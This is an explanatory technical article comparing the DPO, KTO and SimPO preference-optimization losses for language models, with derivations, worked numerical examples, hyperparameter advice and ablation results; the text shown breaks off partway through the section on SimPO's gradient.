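# KTO, SimPO and learning from good-or-bad labels, compared with pairwise preference methods

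## Preference pairs, single labels and the DPO baseline

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and adjust it to write more answers that people like and fewer that they don't. The usual data are preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. The standard loss for such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

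Two later methods each change a different part of DPO. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues' *KTO* (2024), learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024), still learns from pairs of answers, but without the second model that DPO needs during training.

### Policies, log-probabilities and the reference model

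A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer, given the prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a probability distribution over answers, and researchers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because the products are extremely small, researchers work with their natural logarithms, measured in nats. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is never above zero, and it tends to fall as the answer gets longer.

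Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which trainers collect good example answers and raise their log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that SFT gives every token of every example the same weight. SFT can only teach a model to imitate examples, so it cannot make use of bad answers.

At the end of SFT, the trainers keep a frozen copy of the model as the reference model, which is the policy's starting point. An answer's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means that training has made the answer more likely. The average log-ratio over answers sampled from the policy is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move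 apart.

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains the scattering of light in 50 tokens, the other is a 20-token one-liner, and an annotator prefers the longer one. Partway through training the numbers look like this:

| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 50 | 20 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −22 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −65 | −22.5 |
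| Log-ratio | +5 | +0.5 |

The policy is now about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer, and about 1.6 times as likely to write the one-liner. The one-liner is still far more probable under the policy, with a log-probability of −22 against −60 for the preferred answer, largely because it is short.

### From preferences to the DPO loss

To learn from the annotator's choice, a trainer needs some model of how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

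P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference counts. Rewards of 3 and 2 give a 73% preference for the first answer, and so do rewards of 103 and 102. The model is a simplification, since one hidden score per answer leaves no room for annotators who want different things, except as noise.

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy to maximise

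average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The constant β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is only accurate near the answers it trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The method works, but with the usual algorithm, PPO, it requires holding four models in memory (policy, reference, reward model and a value model), as Wang and colleagues note, and generating new answers throughout training.

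DPO avoids reinforcement learning by solving for the best policy algebraically. Lambert goes through the short derivation line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

Start with one prompt. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the whole objective is an average, over the policy's answers, of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

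log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ).

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with high reward. If those scaled values added up to one, the expression would itself be a KL divergence, and it would be smallest when the policy matched them exactly. They don't add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x), which is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer. The best policy is then

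π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 above another's gains a factor of e, about 2.7, in relative probability.

Next, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term is β times the log-ratio. The second depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which subtracts one reward from the other. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only log-ratios, which a trainer can compute. Replace the ideal policy by the one in training, ask for high probability on the preferences in the data, and the loss for one pair is

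DPO loss = −log σ( β × (log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of other answer) ).

Each answer's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. For the blue-sky pair with β = 0.1, that is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the preferred, longer answer and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the other. The margin, the expression inside σ, is the difference between them, 0.45. The policy's implied chance that the annotator prefers the longer answer is σ(0.45), or 61%, and the loss is about 0.49. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

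A training step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The step's size is proportional to σ(other's implicit reward − preferred answer's implicit reward), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.39 later in the example. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore produce larger steps than pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

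The constant β still controls how close the policy stays to the reference model, with larger values keeping it closer. Because the reference model never changes, a trainer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −9.5 would give the same margin of 0.45 and the same loss of 0.49, although the policy would then be less likely than the reference to write either answer. Lambert points to a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the preferred answer's log-probability can still fall.

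### Why one label is not half a pair

Suppose the annotator had seen only the longer answer and marked it good. Keeping only that answer's half of the DPO formula doesn't work. The answer's reward is 0.5 + β log Z(x), and the β log Z(x) term no longer cancels because there is no second reward to subtract.

In an invented example with a log-ratio of +5, the chance of a "good" label, taken to be σ(reward), depends heavily on β log Z(x). If β log Z(x) is 0 for this prompt, the chance is 62%. If it is 3, the chance is 97%, and the label adds almost no information. If it is −3, the chance is 8%, so the label is unexpected and should change the policy a lot. The implied preference for the pair is 61% whichever value is right.

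Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt produce the same preferences between pairs of answers and the same best policy. Training on pairs therefore doesn't require knowing that term, but training on single labels requires it or a substitute, because each label reflects how high one answer's reward is.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so in practice it can only be estimated from samples. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, rewrite it as the average of e^(r/β) over answers from the reference model. Rare answers with very high reward dominate that average. They calculate that a usable estimate takes roughly 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

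So every method for single answers substitutes something for Z(x). Matrenok and colleagues replace an answer's raw reward with its rank among the rewards of reference answers. These ranks are uniformly distributed as long as ties are rare, so Z(x) becomes a known constant, β(e^(1/β) − 1). In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) instead train a second function alongside the policy to predict the missing term for each prompt. KTO compares each log-ratio with a reference point estimated from a batch of examples. Richemond and colleagues describe this as assuming that Z is the same for every prompt in the batch, which would be a strong assumption if their description is right. However, they were promoting a competing method, and KTO's inventors derived their loss differently, from a theory of how people value gains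 and losses.

### Three data formats

The blue-sky question could appear in a dataset in any of these forms:

| Format | Prompt | Answer or answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Why is the sky blue? | The 50-token answer and the 20-token answer | The first is better |
| Single label | Why is the sky blue? | The 50-token answer | Good |
| Numerical score | Why is the sky blue? | The 50-token answer | 4 out of 5 |

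KTO changes the training data from preference pairs to single labels, so a team that has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from its users can train on them directly. SimPO uses the same pairs as DPO but changes the formula, scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone. To use SimPO, that team would first need a way to make pairs.

The main argument for single labels is that they are easier to collect. Richemond and colleagues point out that pairwise comparisons generally come from paid raters, whereas a product's users will rate single answers at a much larger scale. They add that comparisons get harder as models improve, because two strong answers are harder to tell apart. This argument is persuasive for human feedback but weaker when another AI model does the rating, because a model that can score one answer can score four and produce pairs with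 little extra work.

Preference pairs also don't record whether both answers were good or both were bad. Matrenok and colleagues stress the case where both are better than anything the policy currently writes. In that case, a pairwise loss may still make one of them less likely, even though the policy could have learned from both.

Researchers often convert one format into another, and the conversions lose information. Scores are easily turned into pairs, by taking a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, or into labels, by setting a cut-off. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes another loss for single labels, counts a helpfulness score of 5 out of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so the answer that scored 4 in the table would be labelled bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues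 split each pair in two, labelling the preferred answer good and the other bad. They call this assumption naive. It gives the worse of two good answers the same label as gibberish. Turning labels into pairs is harder because it requires two answers to the same prompt with opposite labels, and logs of user feedback normally hold one answer per prompt.

When KTO trains on split pairs, its data still come from pairwise comparisons. This allows a clean comparison with DPO on the same answers, but the results may not carry over to data such as user clicks.

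### The recurring dataset and tests

Many of the experiments train on UltraFeedback, a dataset introduced in Cui, Yuan and colleagues' *UltraFeedback* (2023). It has 63,967 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because the original feedback is numerical, it can be converted into either preference pairs or good-or-bad labels, so both kinds of method can use it.

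AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo itself, over 805 instructions. The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised the baseline model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be verbose instead of concise. To correct for length, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. The same change in prompt raised this length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also increased the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

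Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to 500 technical problem-solving queries with those of an older GPT-4, again with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The Arena-Hard win rates Meng and colleagues report are not corrected for length. GSM8K tests reasoning with school-level maths word problems and checks whether the final answer is right, so a judge's bias towards long answers doesn't affect the scores.

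## How KTO learns from one labelled answer at a time

Pairwise methods compare the two answers in a pair with each other. KTO uses one answer at a time, so it compares that answer's log-ratio with a reference point. The answer counts as a gain if its log-ratio is above that point and as a loss if it is below. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people weigh uncertain outcomes.

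### Prospect theory's value function

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with 80% probability and otherwise loses $100. On average it pays $60, yet most people would accept far less than $60 in cash to skip it. Prospect theory explains this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into how good or bad it feels relative to a reference point z0:

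v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z is at or above z0

v(z) = −λ × (z0 − z)^α if z is below z0

An exponent α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so a second $100 matters less than the first. A λ above 1 produces loss aversion, so people feel a $100 loss more strongly than a $100 gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments had an α of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25.

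With those medians and a reference point of zero, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. The value of the gamble is 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or about 20, which is the same as the value of a certain gain of roughly $30.

The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people overrate the chance of rare or extreme outcomes. KTO leaves it out, on the grounds that people never see the whole distribution of answers a model might give. Liu and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent KTO, later put it back. They assume that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of money, and they derive two changes that apply to both KTO and DPO. The trainer replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy every few steps, and it keeps each token's log-ratio between an upper and a lower limit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct,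 an 8-billion-parameter model, training this way on a fixed set of answers worked as well as training on freshly generated ones, provided the reference model already assigned the fixed answers fairly high probability. This result supports the two changes, but it is much weaker evidence for the assumption about how people perceive text, because Liu and colleagues consider those perceived probabilities intractable to measure and borrow the curve for money.

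### What KTO keeps of the theory

| Part of the theory | Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money won or lost | An answer's log-ratio, in nats |
| Reference point | The level from which a person counts gains and losses | The KL divergence between policy and reference model |
| Curve | A power function with exponent 0.88 | The logistic function σ, with steepness β |
| Loss aversion | Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains | Separate weights for good and bad answers, both 1 by default |
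| Weighting of probabilities | Rare outcomes loom too large | None |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. One source of trouble is that, with an exponent below 1, the power curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, where every answer starts because all log-ratios are zero before training. The logistic function has the same general S-shape, flattening out for gains and losses, but its slope is finite everywhere.

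KTO's curve flattens much faster than the median human curve, though. Between 1 and 50 units above the reference point, its slope falls by 97% with β at 0.1, compared with about 37% for the human curve.

Loss aversion has changed even more. It is absent when both weights are 1. KTO's weights also depend on the label, whereas prospect theory gives extra weight to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's inventors justify this by assuming that, by the end of training, all the good answers will be above the reference point and all the bad ones below it, though they concede that this may not hold during training. They also write that the value function for money almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text. It seems fairest to treat prospect theory as the source of KTO's loss function, and to judge that function by how well it trains models.

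### Human-aware losses

The same paper places KTO in a family that its inventors call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if it is an average over the training data of

a × v( r(x, y) − r̄ )

plus a constant. Here r(x, y) is the answer's log-ratio, possibly rescaled, and r̄ is the average of the same quantity over some distribution of comparison answers. The function v must never decrease, and a is any number other than zero, which may vary from example to example. Only the distribution of comparison answers may depend on the policy or the reference model.

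DPO fits this form, with the other answer in the pair as its comparison answer and log σ as its v. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that PPO's usual loss fits too. The definition also implies a quick test. When the policy and the reference model are the same, every log-ratio is zero, so a human-aware loss must take the same value whatever that model is. Supervised fine-tuning on answers tagged as good or bad fails this test, as does SLiC, an earlier pairwise loss, because both still depend on the model's probabilities. SimPO also fails because it has no reference model.

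A human-aware loss scores answers relative to a reference model and some baseline, but it doesn't necessarily describe human judgment, because its value function v need not have any loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. The inventors chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware", and they don't claim that a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

It is hard to test whether belonging to this family makes a loss work better. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two members (DPO and a simplified PPO) with two non-members (SLiC and tagged fine-tuning) on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The members did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four losses are too few to attribute this difference to family membership, because they also differ in many other ways.

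The simplified PPO gave the more useful result. It trained on a fixed set of answers, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each of the others, and it matched DPO on all but the largest model. This meant that very crude labels might be enough if the loss function had the right form, and KTO was designed to test that.

### The loss

KTO has one formula for each label:

loss for a good answer = λ_D × ( 1 − σ( β × (log-ratio − z0) ) )

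loss for a bad answer = λ_U × ( 1 − σ( β × (z0 − log-ratio) ) )

The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable. The loss falls as a good answer's log-ratio rises above z0 or a bad answer's drops below it. With both weights at 1, each answer's loss lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5.

Suppose the trainer splits the earlier pair of answers about the blue sky, labelling the 50-token answer good and the one-line answer bad, with z0 = 2 and β = 0.1.

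| | 50-token answer | One-liner |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Good | Bad |
| Log-ratio | +5 | +0.5 |
| Distance from z0 | 3 above | 1.5 below |
| Value, σ(β × distance in the wanted direction) | σ(0.3) = 0.57 | σ(0.15) = 0.54 |
| Loss | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Training has made the one-liner more likely, with a log-ratio of +0.5, but it already counts as a loss because its log-ratio is below the reference point, z0. If z0 were zero, the same log-ratio would be above the reference point, which is the wrong side for this answer, and its training loss would be 0.51.

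KTO scores the two answers separately. If the 50-token answer were removed from the dataset, the one-line answer's loss would still be 0.46, as long as z0 stayed the same.

### Estimating the reference point

z0 is defined as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring it would require sampling answers from the policy during training, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a faster estimate. The trainer shifts the answers in each microbatch (the small group of examples that the hardware processes together) by one place, so that each prompt is paired with the answer to a different prompt. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as z0 for every example in the microbatch.

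In an invented microbatch of four, the blue-sky question might be paired with a bread recipe, the request for a bread recipe with a French verb table, and so on. If the four log-ratios are +4, −1, +3 and +2, z0 is their average, 2. If they are −3, +1, −2 and 0, the average is −1, but z0 is set to 0 because it can't be negative.

A mismatched pair, such as a physics question with a recipe as its answer, is useful because the log-ratio measures only how much the answer's probability has changed since training began. Mismatched pairs therefore give a rough estimate of how far the policy has shifted towards this kind of text, whatever the prompt. According to the KTO paper, correctly matched answers would be a poor substitute because people often picked them as especially good or bad examples, and their log-ratios are unusually large.

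A KL divergence can't be negative, but the average of a few log-ratios can, so KTO sets negative averages to zero. This also makes the estimate less variable and biases it upwards. But the estimate, z0, can come out too low if the policy learns to avoid the bad answers whatever the prompt, because their mismatched log-ratios then fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues remark that people's reference points are biased too, since people overweight whatever they have judged recently, though this gives no reason to think the two biases match.

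The trainer treats z0 as a fixed number when calculating how to update the model. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that this makes training more stable. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss on a bad answer by raising z0, which would teach the model to give unrelated answers, such as a recipe in response to a physics question.

The rule also limits z0's effect, because each training step pushes up the good answer's probability with z0 held fixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if a model raises the log-ratio of a good answer bluntly, by becoming more likely to write all sorts of similar text, z0 rises too and the loss doesn't improve. For example, if the blue-sky answer went from +5 to +8 while z0 went from 2 to 5, the loss would stay at 0.43. They conclude that the model has to learn what exactly makes the answer good, but "has to" seems too strong,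 because the calculation of each step leaves out the rise in z0.

The trainer can skip the estimate and set z0 to zero if SFT has already trained the model on the same answers that KTO will treat as good, and the resulting model serves as the reference. The estimate would quickly fall to about zero anyway, and skipping it saves an extra pass through the models. Otherwise, the estimate is necessary, according to the KTO paper.

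Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used a different baseline for diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Even approximating these models' log-probabilities takes a lot of computation, so the team set the reference point to the mean log-ratio of the correctly matched answers in the batch, which KTO's inventors had avoided using. This needs no extra computation and keeps most answers on the steep part of the curve. For a batch holding just the two blue-sky answers, the reference point would be 2.75. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, after an adjustment to the win rates. These results show that KTO can work without the mismatched pairs. They don't show which baseline is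 better, because the trained model was compared only with the original.

### The gradient, and why extreme answers drop out

To see how a label changes the model, write z for the log-ratio minus z0. The slope of σ(βz) is β × σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)). The reference model and z0 are both fixed during the step, so any change in z comes entirely from the policy's log-probability. For a good answer, the gradient of the loss is therefore

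−λ_D × β × σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)) × gradient of log π(y|x)

For a bad answer, the minus sign disappears and λ_U replaces λ_D. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. The value of z0 affects only the size of the step.

That size depends on σ(βz) × (1 − σ(βz)), which is 0.25 at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides. DPO's corresponding factor shrinks on one side only. With β at 0.1, the two compare as follows:

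| Distance in nats | KTO factor, for an answer this far from z0 | DPO factor, for a pair with this gap between log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| −20 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| +50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both stop updating the policy on examples it already gets right. On examples it gets badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates, while KTO's are very small. The blue-sky answers are near the middle of this range, with KTO factors of 0.24 and 0.25.

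The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a 500-token answer reaches a distance of 50 nats if each token's log-probability changes by only 0.1 on average. Long answers can therefore reach the flat parts of the curve sooner than short ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage with noisy data. Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a wrong answer. As other examples teach the policy to avoid such answers, this one's log-ratio falls far below z0, and its label stops having much effect. But the log-ratio of a correct answer that is hard to learn can also fall this far, and the formula treats both cases the same. The researchers acknowledge that KTO may underfit as a result, and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. The protection also doesn't apply at the start of training, when a wrong label affects the policy as much as a right one.

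The factor also applies to the whole answer, so one "bad" label lowers the probability of every token, including those in parts that were fine. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, address this in code by testing each function separately and adding a second KTO loss for the individual functions. If only the last of four functions fails its tests, the added loss lowers the probability of that function and raises the probability of the other three. They report gains over ordinary KTO, mostly on the harder benchmarks. Single labels suit this kind of extension because each function can be labelled without finding a matching one to compare it with.

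### Weights for good and bad answers

The weights λ_D and λ_U matter most when one label is much more common than the other. With equal weights, a dataset of 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones would mostly teach the model what to avoid. Writing n_D and n_U for the numbers of good and bad answers, the inventors recommend keeping

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) between 1 and 1.5.

In this example, that means setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D somewhere between 10 and 15.

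The range comes from trial and error, and the best value depends on the data. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best with imbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, while 1 to 1 worked best on UltraFeedback. KTO's inventors guess that good answers should get the larger share because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

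Tests with equal numbers of good and bad answers also show that KTO's results depend little on human loss aversion. The tests used GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With the weight on bad answers (λ_U) at 1 and the weight on good answers (λ_D) at 0.5, bad answers count twice as much as good ones, the closest the tests come to the human median of 2.25. The model then scored 30.5% on BBH, against 52.6% with equal weights, and 47.0% on GSM8K, against 53.5%. Doubling λ_D instead also lowered the scores, to 45.3% on BBH and 43.0% on GSM8K.

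### Learning rate, β and batch size

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's weights, affects the results more than any other setting. For models of about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5e-6 (0.000005), ten times the usual 5e-7 for DPO, because KTO's rewards tend to be smaller after the reference point is subtracted. If the log-ratios fall for good answers as well as bad ones, the rate is too high, since only those for bad answers should fall. In most of their own comparisons, however, they used DPO's rate for KTO to keep the conditions equal.

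Others use lower learning rates than KTO's inventors recommend. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page, which documents the version of KTO in TRL, the company's open-source training library, gives a default of 1e-6 and advises against going higher for most models when β is 0.1. Ludwig, another open-source library, uses 5e-7 in its examples for both KTO and DPO. Nechnech and colleagues trained KTO at 1e-6 and DPO at 5e-7. Copying DPO's learning rate may make KTO train too slowly, but the tenfold increase that KTO's inventors advise hasn't become the norm in these libraries.

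KTO's inventors suggest setting β to 0.1 in most cases. They recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already trained on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for a reference model that is already strong. They settled on 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B.

Batch size has two meanings here. The effective batch is the number of examples that contribute to one update of the weights, and KTO's inventors recommend 8 to 128. The microbatch is the group from which the trainer estimates z0, and it needs at least two examples because the estimate pairs each prompt with another example's answer. Hugging Face recommends an effective batch of 16 to 128 and at least four examples in each microbatch, and warns that a large effective batch doesn't correct poor estimates of z0 from small microbatches. Ludwig's example uses microbatches of two to make an effective batch of 16, so each estimate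 of z0 would use two log-ratios. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommended an effective batch of 8 to 32.

The loss in TRL has the same form as the inventors' formula. To make mismatched pairs, a 2025 copy of the Hugging Face code shifts the answers by one place before training begins. The trainer must then read the examples in a fixed order, because shuffling them would separate the prepared pairs from their batches. The current library also offers a related loss without z0, which Hugging Face suggests for cases where the good answers are better than what the model would normally write. Hugging Face's upper limit for the ratio of weighted good to bad answers is 4 to 3, slightly below the inventors' limit of 3 to 2.

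### Removing parts of the loss

To find out which parts of KTO matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, for one pass over UltraFeedback with each version. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
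| Concave value (log σ in place of σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Risk-neutral value (a straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference model, λ_D = 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The concave version is the most informative. It uses the same curve as DPO, so the pull on a good answer no longer fades when its log-ratio is very low. Most of the improvement on GSM8K disappears, and the scores are close to the 40.0 and 44.1 that DPO reached on the same data. KTO's lead over DPO in this experiment seems to come from the shape of the curve. The data format can't explain it, because the concave version also trained on single labels.

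The straight line never flattens, so every answer keeps affecting training, and the BBH score collapses. This version still qualifies as a human-aware loss because the line never decreases.

The evidence for z0 is weaker. Every GSM8K score in these tests is a multiple of 0.5, which is what a test of 200 problems would produce. If there were 200, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 4-point drop without z0 is a difference of eight problems. The similar drop on BBH makes a real effect more plausible. Standard KTO also wasn't the best version on every test. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, it scored 31.2, below both the concave version (36.6) and the model before preference training (36.3).

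The version of KTO without a reference model assumes that the reference would give every answer the same probability. The loss then compares an answer's log-probability with the average log-probability of the policy's own answers, so training doesn't require loading a second model. This version kept more than half of standard KTO's improvement on GSM8K and nearly all of it on BBH. It was also more sensitive to λ_D, losing several points on both tests when λ_D was 1.5 or 2 instead of 1.75.

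## How SimPO learns from pairs without a reference model

Meng and colleagues replaced DPO's log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token for two reasons. Running a reference model takes extra time and memory, and DPO's score can rank responses differently from the probabilities the policy uses to generate text.

### Two rankings of the same pair

DPO's score measures change since the start of training, but the finished policy writes from its own probabilities alone. A pair can therefore be in the right order by DPO's score and in the wrong order by the policy's average log-probability, as the blue-sky pair is:

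| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 50 | 20 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −22 |
| Average per token, reference model | −1.30 | −1.125 |
| Average per token, policy | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| DPO's implicit reward, with β = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

DPO gives the preferred answer the higher reward, but that answer's tokens are still less probable on average than those of the one-liner. Training has only narrowed the gap from 0.175 to 0.1 nats per token.

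Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback and checked how often DPO's reward and the model's average log-probability ranked the training pairs differently. In almost half of the pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the model gave the worse answer a higher average log-probability, which is close to the rate expected by chance.

It is debatable whether this is a fault in DPO. The best policy in DPO's derivation multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), so a worse answer may rightly stay more likely if the reference model gave it a much higher probability. Average log-probability is also only a rough guide to what a model will write. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and picks one, does rank by it. But on AlpacaEval 2 Meng and colleagues sampled one token at a time, which never compares the averages of whole answers. Better support for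 SimPO's reward is that it ranked pairs held out of training correctly more often than DPO's did.

### Step one: dividing by length

The simplest way to remove the reference model is to use an answer's total log-probability as its reward. In the blue-sky pair, the preferred answer totals −60 and the other −22, mostly because the preferred answer is longer. Its average log-probability would have to rise from −1.2 to above −0.44 nats per token for it to overtake the other answer. Meng and colleagues warn that inflating the probability of long answers like this can cause the model to degenerate.

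SimPO divides by the number of tokens, written |y|:

SimPO reward = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x)

With β = 2, the rewards are 2 × −1.2 = −2.4 for the preferred answer and 2 × −1.1 = −2.2 for the one-liner. SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO's usual 0.1 because average log-probabilities per token differ by tenths of a nat, while log-ratios summed over whole answers differ by several nats.

### Step two: the target margin

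SimPO also subtracts a constant γ, the target margin, inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − γ )

Putting the length-normalised rewards into this formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β × (average log-probability of preferred answer − average log-probability of other answer) − γ )

For the blue-sky pair with β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside σ is −2.4 + 2.2 − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is about 1.46. DPO's margin for the same pair was +0.45, with a loss of 0.49. So DPO scores the pair in the right order, while SimPO scores it in the wrong order and well short of the target margin.

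The margin makes the formula a poor description of how people choose. If two answers have equal rewards and γ is 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that an annotator prefers A to B and a 27% chance that the annotator prefers B to A, although the two should sum to 100%. In Bradley-Terry models of sport, such a constant represents the home advantage, and SimPO always gives it to the worse answer. The margin is meant to keep the training signal strong after the preferred answer's reward becomes slightly higher, much as a margin between classes can help a classifier handle new examples.

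Dividing γ by β gives the target gap in nats per token. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the target is 0.5, so the preferred answer's tokens should be about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as probable, on average, as the other answer's. If the one-liner stayed at −1.1, the 50-token answer would have to reach −0.6, raising its total log-probability from −60 to −30. The target is soft, since the loss is 0.69 at exactly 0.5 nats and keeps falling as the gap widens.

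The values that Meng and colleagues used correspond to very different gaps:

| Model | β | γ | Target gap, γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

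The researchers trained the Base models with supervised fine-tuning, then on UltraFeedback's existing answers. The Instruct models were already tuned to follow instructions, so the researchers sampled five new answers per prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The average log-probability of the preferred answers also dropped.

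### What one training step changes

SimPO's gradient differs from DPO's in the weight on each pair and in the division by length. Without their leading minus signs, the two gradients are:

DPO: β × w × ( gradient of log π(preferred) − gradient of log π(other) )

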